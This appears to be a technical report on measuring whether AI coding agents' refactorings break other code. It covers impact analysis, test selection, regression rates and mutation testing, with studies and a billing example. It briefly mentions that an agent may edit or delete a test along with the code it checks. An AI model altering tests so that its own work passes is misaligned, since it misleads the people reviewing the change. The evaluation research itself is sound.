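Commit history revealed duplicated logic, code that no test ran, and functions connected only through a database, a file or a shared text string such as a web address. It also gave false alarms, often because a developer had put unrelated changes in one commit. Traces were more precise among the top five suggestions (0.71 against 0.49), but history was more precise among the top 60 (0.41 against 0.32). A combined ranking never had the highest average precision. These figures cover only functions that at least one method found, so they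 don't show how many both missed.

### Configuration, data formats and outside services

Code graphs miss some dependencies. *EA-Graph* (2026) points out that they usually treat a lookup table as one item and ignore its entries. If someone deleted one currency from `RATES`, the graph could show which functions read the table but not which of them need that currency. Build settings also influence which code a change affects. *Assessing the Exposure of Software Changes* notes that a change meant only for Windows may affect other platforms, and presents a tool that reads the build instructions to work out where a change applies.

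In *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts*, Seedat (2026) proposes putting configuration values and written requirements in the same graph as functions, then using both the graph's links and similarity of wording to find what a change affects. In a demonstration, this method found affected items that shared no words with the change, but it was tried on only five changes to a payment subsystem.

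Data formats can connect programs that never call each other. If a refactoring reorders the columns in a file that accounting software imports, the software may read amounts as dates. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that a small edit to a default timeout or data storage format can affect many modules. It suggests graphs of the connections between services as one way to judge how critical a component is. Someone has to build such a graph from network records or deployment files, because the calling program may be in another team's repository or belong to another company. In that case, an analysis confined to one repository will miss that program.

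### Combining program analysis with language models

A language model can help to narrow down a long list of candidates, but it does badly without one. In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) asked GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to predict the affected code. Their later paper reports a median F1 score of 0.0%, which means that the predictions contained nothing correct on at least half of the commits.

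*From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) describes RIPPLE, which starts from one edited method and a bug report. It collects the methods that changed in up to 100 recent commits touching the same file, then adds methods connected to them by calls or by belonging to the same class. One language model writes a plan for the change. Another reads the plan and short summaries of the candidate methods, one connected group at a time, and picks those it predicts the change will affect. RIPPLE repeats this selection several times and keeps only the methods picked every time.

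The researchers tested it on 100 bug fixes from Apache Java projects, using GPT-4o. The correct answer was the set of other methods the developer changed in the same commit.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Co-change history alone | 4.9% | 17.1% |
| Calls and shared classes alone | 7.6% | 64.7% |
| Text similarity alone | 11.9% | 25.2% |
| RIPPLE, keeping methods picked every time | 28.2% | 36.3% |
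| RIPPLE, keeping methods picked at least once | 17.5% | 51.3% |

RIPPLE's candidate list had a recall of 76.8% and a precision of 6.3% before the language model narrowed it down. The model removed most of the false alarms, but also over half of the correct answers. The shorter list may suit a developer who wants fewer methods to check. Someone searching for hidden breakage would do better to start from the full list, although it would contain roughly 400 methods in an average-sized project from this benchmark.

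The test was also somewhat easier than real use, because the researchers started from the changed method with the most connections to the others, which they could identify only from the finished fix. When a model chose the starting point from the bug report instead, RIPPLE's F1 score fell from 25.0% to 20.6%.

katIA, the system in Stengg and colleagues' 2026 paper, starts from the direct callers and callees of the edited code, along with related classes and fields. A language model then removes unlikely candidates and adds others. One version does this with a single prompt. Another divides the work among three agents, which gather evidence, revise the list and format the result.

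The researchers labelled 263 commits from 22 Java projects by hand, separating the edits that fixed the bug from those the fix made necessary. This was difficult even for experts, because when three experts labelled the same 100 commits, their sets of affected code overlapped by only 51% on average before they discussed the differences.

Static analysis alone had a precision of 15.8% and a recall of 23.5%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single prompt doubled precision to 31.9% and left recall almost unchanged at 23.1%. The three agents reached a precision of 32.9% and a recall of 33.8%. With looser matching of names, the agents' F1 score was 33.3%, compared with 25.0% for RIPPLE, but the two systems were tested on different commits, and katIA's test included more kinds of code.

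Even the best version missed about two thirds of the affected code. Current agents might do much better, since the studies used small or older models and katIA's model could not open the repository. The answer key would still be a problem, because both studies count code as affected only if the developer changed it. If the developer who edited `get_rate` had overlooked the invoice job, a tool that found the job would have lost marks.

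### Why a warning is not a failure

In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (October 2026), Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson applied impact analysis to refactorings written by language models. The study is unrelated to the RIPPLE tool. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each tried to refactor 150 files from 15 Java repositories, once from a single prompt and once in a multi-agent workflow. The models received a list of each file's callers and instructions to preserve what those callers used. Of the 1,500 attempts, 1,455 produced a complete file.

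The researchers' software compared each file before and after its rewrite, and flagged 93.8% of the rewrites as high risk. It flagged a rewrite if, for example, a public method's parameters had changed, or if at least five imports or other dependencies had been added or removed. Neither necessarily changes what the program does. Of the 864 rewrites with recorded reasons, 150 were high risk only because of the dependency rule. Raising that rule's threshold from five to twenty lowered the flagged share to 82.6%.

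A more direct sign of trouble was much rarer. In 7.3% of the rewrites, at least one caller used a method that the software could no longer find in the new file. Some of these cases may be false alarms, because the software recognised methods by text patterns and the researchers did not compile the rewrites. Most of the real ones would be visible failures, since Java code that calls a missing method normally does not compile.

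The same rules would probably miss the fault in the billing system. The new `get_rate` has the same name, the same parameter and no new imports, and every caller can still find it. A separate check for changes in exception handling and program logic, which flagged 19.9% of the rewrites, might have flagged this one. But the software can miss callers that use reflection, so it might not have linked the change to the invoice job.

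Tests could in principle show how many of the flagged rewrites were faulty. The software found relevant tests for 395 of them, all from the multi-agent workflow, but only 65 produced a conclusive result. Sixty passed, including 50 that had been flagged as high risk, and five showed a regression.

The pass rate of about 92% covers only the 65 rewrites whose tests gave a clear answer, so it does not show that 92% of the rewrites were safe. Tests for the other 330 were inconclusive. The regression rate among all 395 was 1.3% if those 330 would all have passed, and 84.8% if they would all have failed. The true rate is unlikely to be near the upper end, but the data do not rule it out, and they provide even less evidence about the 1,060 rewrites with no usable tests.

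### Using an impact set in an evaluation

An impact set lists the places an evaluator needs to check. All four callers of `get_rate` belong on the list, but the agent updated three of them correctly and broke one. To find the broken one, the evaluator has to examine each caller, for instance by passing it an unknown currency before and after the change. The evaluator can also plant bugs in the listed places to see whether the existing tests fail.

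Because the methods miss different things, it makes sense to merge their lists and add by hand any outside programs known to use the same data or services. For the billing system, that would mean checking 12 places instead of three, plus the accounting software. Eight of the 12 would turn out not to call `get_rate`.

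## What can rerunning the existing tests show?

The easiest way to check the places in an impact set is to rerun the project's existing tests. How much a pass shows depends on which tests ran and what they check.

### Rerunning all the tests or only some

The billing system has only 40 quick tests, so there is little reason not to run them all. Larger projects take longer to test. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) examines ten Python projects, seven of which SWE-bench also uses. A full test run took about eight and a half minutes on average, and 23 minutes for SymPy, a mathematics library. An agent that ran the full suite after each of 50 edits to SymPy would spend about 19 hours on testing.

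Regression test selection saves time by rerunning only the tests that a change could affect. *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) explains that a selection tool records the code each test depends on. After a change, the tool runs the tests that depend on the changed code and updates the record. If the file containing `get_rate` changes, the tool reruns every test that depends on that file.

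Rothermel and Harrold (1996), in *Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques*, call a selection method safe if it picks every existing test that can expose a fault in the modified program. No procedure can identify exactly those tests, so safe methods aim for a larger set, the tests that run new or changed code or that used to run code the change deleted. A test outside this set should give the same result as before, provided that three assumptions hold:

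- The old program passed every test.
- Someone can tell which tests are obsolete because the required behaviour has changed.
- Everything except the code stays the same between the two runs.

*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (1997), a later paper by the same researchers, gives an algorithm for choosing which tests to rerun. It represents the old and new versions of a function as graphs, with arrows from each statement to those that can follow it, and records which tests followed each arrow in the old version. It then goes through both graphs in step and, wherever the next statements differ, selects every test that followed the arrow leading there. The paper's example function averages the numbers in a file and has three tests: an empty file, a file containing −1 (an error), and a file containing 1, 2 and 3. If a programmer changes only the statement that reports the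 error, the algorithm selects only the test with −1.

A test selection method is called "safe" if the tests it picks find every fault that the full suite would find. They find no others, so a change that passes them may still be broken. In the billing system, the full set of 40 tests misses the skipped invoices, so a safe selection would miss them too.

Ekstazi, a test selection tool for Java, records which files each test uses as it runs. Wang and colleagues built EkstaP, a similar tool for Python, and compared it on 500 commits with the existing tool BabelRTS and their own method, NameRTS.

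| Tool | Test files skipped | Commits with no affected test missed |
|---|---|---|
| EkstaP | 7.4% | 100% |
| BabelRTS | 28.4% | 76.6% |
| NameRTS | 69.9% | 99.6% |

EkstaP could skip very little because importing one Python module often loads many others. The average test file loaded 83% of the project's source files. BabelRTS skipped more, partly by ignoring some of these imports, but missed affected tests on nearly a quarter of the commits. NameRTS tracks functions and variables instead of whole files. It starts with possible links from code that uses a name to everything with that name, then discards those that earlier test runs or the surrounding code make implausible.

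NameRTS missed affected tests on two commits. In one, an outside library called back into the project, and the tool does not analyse library code. In the other, an earlier test had left data in a shared cache, so a later test never ran the function that would have shown its dependence on the changed code. As with the invoice job, the project's source code doesn't show either link.

Agents often choose tests by their own judgement. *Done, But Still Working* (November 2026) examined the first passing test run in 893 attempts by Qwen3.6-27B to fix issues. In 52% of them, the agent had run the file or module that holds the benchmark's hidden tests, which determine whether the fix works. In 21% it had run other tests from the repository, and in 5% it had run only a script of its own. The rest could not be classified. Even when the agent had picked the right file or module, 28% of the patches failed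 the hidden tests.

### Test order and unreliable tests

Test prioritisation keeps every test but first runs those most likely to fail. Alves (2015) proposed a version for refactoring that orders tests by where particular refactorings tend to have effects. This gives an agent earlier warning of a fault, but the final result is the same if all the tests run. If time runs out, the tests still in the queue provide no evidence.

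Some tests pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code. The obstacles to controlled testing that Rothermel and Harrold list include random program behavior, dependence on time, and interaction with the outside environment. A billing test that compares two dates might fail only when midnight falls between them, and if that happened after a refactoring, the failure would look like a regression.

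Even if each test rarely fails at random, a large set of tests will often produce a false alarm. Suppose a project has 108 tests, and each fails at random, independently of the others, once in 1,000 runs. About 10% of harmless changes would then appear to break something. An evaluator can reduce these false alarms by running the old program several times and setting aside tests whose results vary, but will then miss any breakage that only those tests would have caught. Rerunning a failed test until it passes could also hide a timing fault that the refactoring introduced.

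### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench divide their tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct change, so they check whether the agent made the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the original code and should still pass afterward, so they check for regressions. The benchmark applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the repository and runs both groups. An agent resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

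For the change to `get_rate`, a fail-to-pass test would check that an unknown currency raises an exception, and the 40 existing tests would be the pass-to-pass group. A refactoring that changes no function's behaviour has no natural fail-to-pass tests, so the evaluator needs another way to check whether the agent restructured anything.

A benchmark can exclude obsolete tests by running its tests before and after applying the reference patch written by a human developer. If an old test required `get_rate` to return `None`, it would fail after the patch, and the benchmark would leave it out. But the same procedure would leave out a sound test of the invoice job if the human had broken the job too, so an agent would lose no points for making the same mistake.

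The two groups can't replace each other. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) simulated trimming 6,724 agent patches by removing whatever the pass-to-pass tests did not require. The trimming removed 2,540 pieces of code that the study's fuller check found necessary.

An agent's own tests are not a good substitute for the existing ones either. In *TensorBench* (June 2026), a benchmark built on a numerical computing framework, 68.6% of Claude 4.7's failed attempts passed at least 90% of the new tests the agent had written. 44.1% of Codex 5.3's failed attempts and 65.4% of Gemini 3.1's broke at least one existing test.

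Evaluators should also run the tests as they were before the agent started, because an agent may edit or delete a test along with the code it checks.

### How much refactored code do existing tests run?

Coverage is the share of code that runs during testing. In *An Empirical Investigation into the Impact of Refactoring on Regression Testing*, Rachatasumrit and Kim (2012) measured it for refactored code in the Java projects JMeter, XML Security and Ant. They used a tool to find refactorings between successive releases and removed false matches by hand. Existing tests ran 160 of the 738 refactored methods and fields, or 22%, compared with 28% of all methods and fields. Coverage of refactored methods and fields ranged from 4 of 50 in one JMeter release to 24 of 34 in one XML Security release.

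Of the 80 tests that newly failed, 39 ran refactored code, but refactoring may not have caused all of those failures. Many of the edits mixed refactoring with other changes, and in one case the fault occurred before the test reached the refactored method.

A follow-up, *An Empirical Study on Refactoring Activity* (2014), found similar coverage. Tests covered 117 of 389 refactorings in JFreeChart (30%) and 188 of 670 in JMeter (28%). A third project, JEdit, had no test coverage.

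More recent evidence covers agents' changes in general. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests (proposed changes) that agents wrote and projects accepted. In results from July 2026, existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in 213 Java pull requests, but only 27.0% in 1,664 Python ones. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines.

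The only separate figure for refactoring comes from 44 Python pull requests that also changed tests. Existing tests ran 42.9% of the changed lines, and the agents' test changes raised this to 46.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. The small sample leaves out refactorings without test changes and probably misses those labelled as something else, since Horikawa and colleagues found that 36.6% of agents' refactoring operations were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring.

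Low coverage also occurs without agents. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compared Java pull requests within the same projects, counting only those that changed both tests and production code. Tests ran an estimated 51.3% of the new lines when an agent had taken part and 48.1% when there was no sign of one. The difference was not statistically significant.

These figures show that a passing suite often leaves much of the edited code unrun. We can't tell from them whether coverage has improved since 2012, because the studies counted different things in different projects.

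High coverage of the edited code can also be misleading. The agent changed one line of `get_rate`, so a single test with an ordinary currency would bring coverage of the edited code to 100%, even if no test started the invoice job. An evaluator should therefore measure coverage of the whole impact set.

Error handling needs particular attention. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests missed 81.0% of the lines agents had added in Python's error-catching blocks. The figure for Java was 86.0%, but it was based on only 43 lines. The fault in the invoice job depends on this kind of code.

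A test can also run a line without checking its result, and such a test could not detect the skipped invoices. Milanese and colleagues found no explicit check in 6.4% of the test methods added with agents' help and 10.6% of those added without it, although some of these may check results in helper functions.

### Three ways to count regressions

Suppose an agent makes n changes. For change i, let mᵢ be the number of pass-to-pass tests and bᵢ the number that now fail. Then:

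test-level rate = (b₁ + … + bₙ) / (m₁ + … + mₙ)

change-level rate = (number of changes with bᵢ ≥ 1) / n

The test-level rate is the share of tests broken, and the change-level rate is the share of changes that break at least one test. The two rates can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose two agents each make ten changes, with 100 tests for each change. Agent A breaks 50 tests with one change and none with the others. Agent B breaks one test with each of five changes. Agent A has the higher test-level rate (5% versus 0.5%) but the lower change-level rate (10% versus 50%).

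| | Test-level rate | Change-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5.0% | 10% |
| Agent B | 0.5% | 50% |

Agent B looks ten times better by the first measure and five times worse by the second. The change-level rate is more useful to a reviewer deciding whether to accept a change, because one broken test may mean that customers receive no invoices. But the change-level rate is also more sensitive to unreliable tests. In the example with 108 tests, random failures would produce a change-level rate of about 10% but a test-level rate of only 0.1%.

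Neither rate accounts for how serious a failure is. A severity-weighted count gives each broken test a weight and divides the total by n. Missing invoices might have a weight of 100 and a misplaced heading 1. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results. If ten tests fail because of the same fault, it makes sense to count that fault once.

### How the rates disagree in TDAD

*TDAD* (March 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The paper's tool builds a graph of a Python project from its calls, imports and class inheritance, and links each test to the code it exercises. It infers many of these links from file names, for example by connecting `test_rates.py` to `rates.py`.

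The tool scores tests by how strongly they are connected to a changed file. Tests that exercise the changed code directly score highest, followed by tests connected through shared files or a chain of up to three calls, then tests that only import the file. By default, the tool keeps at most 50 tests. It writes the results to a text file called the test map. The agent gets a 20-line instruction to make its fix, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

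Some of the tool's links are guesses, and it limits the number of tests, so its selection is not safe in Rothermel and Harrold's sense. It also relies on static analysis, so it would miss the invoice job's call to `get_rate`.

The researchers tried three set-ups on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The first used a default prompt. The second used a prompt instructing the agent to follow test-driven development, which means writing tests before the code. The third combined those instructions with the test map.

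| | Default prompt | Write tests first | Write tests first, with test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty patches | 14 | 25 | 26 |
| Pass-to-pass tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Test-level rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke a test | 26 of 86 (30.2%) | 25 of 75 (33.3%) | 25 of 74 (33.8%) |
| Issues resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |

The test map cut the test-level rate by 70% compared with the default prompt, while the change-level rate rose slightly. *TDAD* reports the change-level rate as 33.3%, but 25 of 74 is 33.8%.

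Empty patches explain the rise. The researchers left them out of both rates because an agent that edits nothing can't break anything. The agent submitted 12 more empty patches with the map than with the default prompt. Across all 100 tasks, the share that ended in a regression was almost the same, at 26% with the default prompt and 25% with the map.

The researchers suggest that agents avoided making changes when the map showed a risk. That may have happened sometimes, but agents told to write tests first left 25 patches empty without any map. A fairer comparison would include only the tasks for which every set-up produced a non-empty patch, and report the empty patches separately.

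The fall in the test-level rate depends on two tasks. With the default prompt, the agent's patches for these tasks, both in the astronomy library Astropy, broke 322 and 80 tests, or 402 of the 562 failures. With the map, the agent broke 12 tests on the first task and submitted nothing on the second. Without those two tasks, the rates are 1.8% with the default prompt and 1.7% with the map.

A patch that breaks all 322 of its tests has probably stopped part of the program from loading. Preventing such failures is useful, but any developer would notice them. The test-level rate therefore gives the most weight to the failures least likely to stay hidden.

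The same caution applies to the finding that telling an agent to write tests first, without saying which existing tests matter, raised the rate from 6.08% to 9.94%. *TDAD* suggests that the longer instructions took up limited context and encouraged more ambitious edits. But four patches account for 683 of the 799 failures, and on two of the four tasks involved, the default agent had submitted nothing. Without the five tasks that *TDAD* lists as severe, the test-level rates are 1.8% for the default prompt, 1.6% for writing tests first and 1.7% with the map. Removing the worst cases after seeing the results is not a fair way to estimate the effect, but it shows that the other tasks contribute little to it.

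The model was also weak by 2026 standards. The researchers ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, compressed to four bits per parameter, on consumer hardware, with a context window of 32,000 tokens and at most 15 minutes per task. It resolved 31% of the tasks with the default prompt, compared with about 52% for the same model in a fuller harness. In a second experiment, on 25 tasks with a compressed Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, no patch broke a test with or without the tool. The number of resolved tasks rose from six to eight, too small a difference to mean much.

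### Weak tests make a project look safer

All these rates count only breakage that an existing test can detect. Suppose an agent breaks something in 20 of every 100 changes to each of two projects. If one project's tests detect 80% of the breakages and the other's detect 20%, the measured change-level rates will be 16% and 4%. The project with the weaker tests will look four times safer, although the agent broke both equally often.

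To correct for this, an evaluator needs to know how much breakage the tests can detect. Coverage sets a rough upper limit, since a test can't detect a fault in code that never affects its run. The mutation score, the share of planted bugs that the tests catch, is a more direct estimate.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), published in November, tested agents on chains of requests in the same codebase and kept hidden tests for each earlier request. It found 1,251 places where an agent's edit made a previously passing test fail. In 1,111 of them, the failures included hidden tests from an earlier request, and in 126 only the original repository's tests failed. An evaluator with only the original tests would probably have missed most of this breakage.

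## How can planted bugs show what a test suite would miss?

Mutation testing plants bugs in a program and runs the tests to measure how well the test suite detects them. A tool creates each mutant, a copy of the program with one small bug, by applying a rule called a mutation operator. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used a Java tool whose operators replace constants, change symbols such as `<` and `+`, alter branch conditions and delete statements. The suite detects a mutant if any test fails on it, and a mutant that passes every test is said to survive.

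The course notes *Lecture 2* give an example that looks like this in Python:

```python
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return a
    return b
```

One mutant changes `<` to `>`, so the function returns the larger number, and almost any test detects it. Another deletes the `if` statement, so the function always returns `b`. A test that calls `smaller(2, 1)` misses this mutant because it still returns 1, the right answer, but a test that calls `smaller(1, 2)` detects it. A third mutant changes `<` to `<=`. The two versions take different paths only when the numbers are equal, and then both return the same value. This mutant is equivalent to the original, so no test can detect it.

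If a suite detects D of M mutants, and E of the M are equivalent to the original, then

mutation score = D / (M − E)

With only the test `smaller(2, 1)`, the score is 1/2. Adding `smaller(1, 2)` raises it to 1. In a real program, E, the number of equivalent mutants, is hard to find. No procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so someone has to inspect the surviving mutants by hand. Many studies leave equivalent mutants in the total, which makes the score too low.

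A surviving mutant that isn't equivalent to the original code points to a missing check. Suppose a tool removes the line `rate = DEFAULT_RATE` from the invoice job. None of the 40 tests gives the job an unknown currency, so the mutant survives. A test that used an unknown currency and checked that the job produced an invoice for the right amount would detect the mutant, and would also have exposed the agent's mistake.

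The main drawback is time, because every mutant needs its own test run. SymPy's full suite takes 23 minutes, so testing 1,000 mutants would take about 16 days on one machine. Evaluators can shorten this by running only the tests that reach the changed line, stopping at the first failure, and testing a random sample of the mutants.

### Do mutants behave like real bugs?

Just and colleagues collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They compared 480 pairs of the developers' test suites, with and without a test that exposed the bug. Adding the test increased the number of mutants (copies of the program with a small planted bug) that the suite detected in 362 pairs (75%). In 258 pairs, the added test covered no new statements, but the suite still detected more mutants in 153 of them (59%). Mutation scores can therefore reflect improvements in a test suite that statement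 coverage does not.

For 73% of the bugs, at least one mutant was detected only by tests that expose the bug. The researchers examined the other 95 bugs by hand. They found that better operators could have imitated 32 of them, but they found no suitable operator for the remaining 63 (about 17% of all the bugs). Some of the bugs the standard operators missed are easy to introduce during refactoring, such as swapping two arguments of the same type, or reading a stored value directly instead of calling the method that prepares it first.

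Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this study had not accounted for test suite size. A larger suite usually detects more mutants and more real bugs because it contains more tests. Papadakis's team drew thousands of random suites from the tests of nine C and Java programs. When the suites varied in size, the correlation between mutation score and detecting a real bug was mostly between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, it fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20. Only about 1% of mutants had a similarity to the real bug above 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that exactly the same tests detect both.

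In the same experiment, among suites of equal size, the 10% with the highest mutation scores detected real bugs more often than randomly chosen suites did, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java bugs and 46 for the C bugs. These averages appear to cover only bugs with a statistically significant difference, 138 of 231 in Java and 59 of 68 in C. Adding tests until few mutants survive is therefore a reasonable way to improve a suite, even though a small difference between two scores means little.

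Neither study shows that a suite that detects 65% of mutants would detect about 65% of what an agent breaks. A suite with a higher score can detect more real bugs than another while both detect far fewer than their scores suggest. Just and colleagues left equivalent mutants in and deliberately did not interpret the absolute scores. The most direct evidence comes from an older and narrower study, Andrews (2005), which examined several programs and concluded that mutants resemble real faults. According to Papadakis and colleagues, the tests in that study detected similar shares of mutants and real faults, but there were only 38 real faults, all from one C program. Andrews also found that hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones, so evaluators who invent their own bugs may make a test suite look worse than it is.

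### Undoing an agent's patch one block at a time

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, a Microsoft study from November 2026, used planted bugs to assess the tests around agents' changes. It covers 7,660 successful runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of those runs, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages.

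The researchers first measured how much of each patch was necessary. They split it into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests. They counted a block as needed if undoing it made a test fail. In their worked example, a function should return `None` for an empty date but raises an error instead. An agent's patch contains the fix, a type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. A test fails only when the fix is undone, so one of the four blocks is needed.

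The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer on SWE-bench Verified, but most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%). On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's. On DeepSWE, the figures were 79.7% for agents and 78.5% for developers. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash had similar resolve rates, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks of code per task and Gemini left 1.23. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while making the fix itself, so little of the unneeded code was forgotten debugging code.

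Undoing a block is much like planting a bug. If the tests pass both with and without the block, they can't detect what it does. To find out what such blocks did, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code. They then ran the scripts with the block, without it, and on the developer's version. Of 3,559 blocks that could be undone without failing the tests, 3,151 (89%) changed the program's behaviour.

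In 1,263 cases (35.5%), the developer's version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the block did something useful that the tests did not check. In 1,586 cases (44.6%), the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block, so the agent had probably made a change that nobody asked for. Some of those changes may be harmless or even improvements, but the benchmark's tests would not catch any that were regressions.

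When the useful blocks are counted as needed, the comparison reverses and developers lead agents by 97.0% to 92.5%. That standard favours developers because it compares their blocks with their own patches. When the researchers counted every block that changed behaviour as needed, the agents were slightly ahead, at 97.8%.

The researchers also tried removing unneeded code automatically. Models that reviewed their own patches found 35.5% of it, and 65.7% of what they removed was unneeded. Another method removed every block that the agent's tests and the existing tests could pass without. It found 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of its removals were mistakes, and 10.9% of the patches no longer passed the benchmark's tests. Those patches had lost necessary code, and none of the tests available to the agent could detect the loss.

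### How many planted bugs did the tests detect?

For the mutation experiment, the researchers planted 1,962 bugs in agents' patches for 271 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They chose patches that changed both code and tests, and ran several sets of tests on each mutant.

| Tests | All mutants | Mutants in needed code | Mutants in unneeded code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests in the test files the agent edited | 45.6% | not reported | not reported |
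| Tests the agent added or changed | 68.1% | 73.2% | 31.2% |
| The benchmark's task tests | 77.1% | 83.4% | 31.2% |
| Task tests plus the behaviour scripts | 84.7% | not reported | not reported |

Even the benchmark's task tests missed nearly a quarter of the bugs, although some of those bugs may not change the code's behavior. Tests that agents had added or strengthened caught 102 of the bugs that the task tests missed. The task tests' low catch rate in unneeded code is partly circular, because code counts as "unneeded" if those tests passed without it. But the agents' own tests show the same drop.

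The 45.6% covers only the test files that the agent edited, not the repositories' full test suites. Those tests also predate the fix, so they could not check behaviour that it introduced. A refactoring should introduce no new behaviour, so existing tests might do better there.

All of these mutants were in lines that the agent had changed. The scores therefore measure how well the tests catch faults in the edited code, and give little indication of whether they would catch one in a distant caller. In the billing agent's case, the same method would have put bugs in `get_rate` and the three callers the agent rewrote, but none in the invoice job. Just and colleagues likewise mutated only the classes that a bug fix had changed, so their evidence for mutants also comes from bugs planted close to the real one.

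### Planting bugs where a change could cause damage

To measure whether tests would notice breakage elsewhere, an evaluator can plant bugs throughout the impact set and report the results by location. Suppose the evaluator plants ten in `get_rate` and ten in its four callers:

| Location | Planted | Detected | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_rate` | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Its callers | 10 | 4 | 40% |
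| Both | 20 | 13 | 65% |

The pooled score of 65% doesn't show how poorly the tests protect the callers, and it depends on how many bugs are planted in each place. With 50 bugs in `get_rate` and 10 in the callers, the same tests would score 82% (49 of 60) without protecting the callers any better.

The overall detection rate of 40% could hide a difference between locations. If seven of the ten bugs were in the three ordinary callers and three were in the invoice job, the tests might have detected four of the seven and none of the three. Ten bugs are too few to rely on, since the 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 10 runs from 12% to 74%. An evaluator would need many more bugs in each location, or several similar refactorings, to get a useful estimate.

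The best lines to alter in a caller are those that depend on the changed function's return value. In the invoice job, these are the check for `None`, the default rate and the call to `send`. A bug in an unrelated part of the job, such as the invoice heading, would show how well the job is tested in general but not whether the tests would catch breakage caused by a change to `get_rate`.

### Imitating an agent's mistakes

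Standard operators make small local changes, but an agent with a partial view tends to get the connection between two pieces of code wrong. An evaluator can imitate this by starting from a correct refactoring, in which all four callers handle the new exception, and then planting faults such as these:

- **An unconverted caller.** Put the old code back in the invoice job, so that it expects `None` and skips invoices in unknown currencies.
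- **A changed default.** Make one caller use a rate of 1.0 where it used to use `DEFAULT_RATE`, so that customers receive invoices for the wrong amount.
- **A swallowed error.** Make a caller ignore the exception where staff used to see a warning.

If a refactoring touches several callers, an evaluator can automatically leave one unconverted by undoing one block of the correct patch. Ordinary mutation tools can change some defaults by replacing a constant. Wrong defaults may be especially easy to miss, since the task tests in the Microsoft experiment detected only 66.3% of bugs that altered constants, compared with 88.5% of bugs that altered conditions.

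Language models can write more varied faults. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (July 2026) had GPT-5-mini write 280 faulty fixes for each bug report. For some, the model was told to suppress an error without removing its cause, repair only one of several callers, handle only the input used in a test, or substitute a similar but wrong operation. The rest had no such instruction.

The study used these fixes to judge 1,104 fail-to-pass tests that other systems had written from bug reports. For each test, the researchers counted the faulty fixes that it accepted but the project's own test rejected. They then split the tests at the median into a strict half, which accepted fewer of these fixes, and a lax half. Each test was given to an agent, also running GPT-5-mini, that was trying to fix the same bug. The share of bugs the agent fixed rose from 67.3% to 75.8% with a strict test and stayed at 69.5% with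 a lax one.

This result suggests that model-written bugs are a useful way to measure test quality, because the tests that rejected more of them also helped an agent more. The gain depended on which system had written the tests, ranging from 4.9 points for one system's strict tests to 13.8 for another's. The bugs also reflect the kinds of mistakes GPT-5-mini treats as plausible, and a model that has never seen a job like the one that sends the invoices may not generate a bug that breaks it.

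In the same study, when an agent wrote a fix and a test in the same run, both were wrong on 19.9% of 433 issues, compared with the 10.6% expected if the two kinds of error were independent. Some issues are harder than others, which may explain part of the excess, but a shared misunderstanding could also cause both errors. For example, an agent that doesn't know about the invoice job won't write a test for it. Mutants don't come from the agent's misunderstandings, so the 68.1% in the Microsoft experiment may overstate how often agents' tests catch agents' own mistakes.

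Planted bugs can improve tests as well as measure them. The researchers had an agent write a test before attempting a fix, then strengthen the test and the fix in up to five rounds against newly planted bugs. This raised the share of issues it resolved from 61.4% to 69.4%, but most of the gain disappeared if the agent skipped either the early test or the strengthening. SWE-ABS uses a related method to strengthen the tests in benchmarks.

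### Using real wrong patches

Evaluators can collect agents' real mistakes instead of inventing them. For *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gathered 54,830 wrong patches and 27,749 correct ones that agents had produced for 619 tasks, using the tasks' official tests to tell them apart. They then had 12 combinations of model and harness write tests for the same tasks, and checked which patches those tests accepted. The results below are from October 2026. The last column gives the share of tasks on which the tests classified every patch correctly and also reproduced the original bug.

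| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
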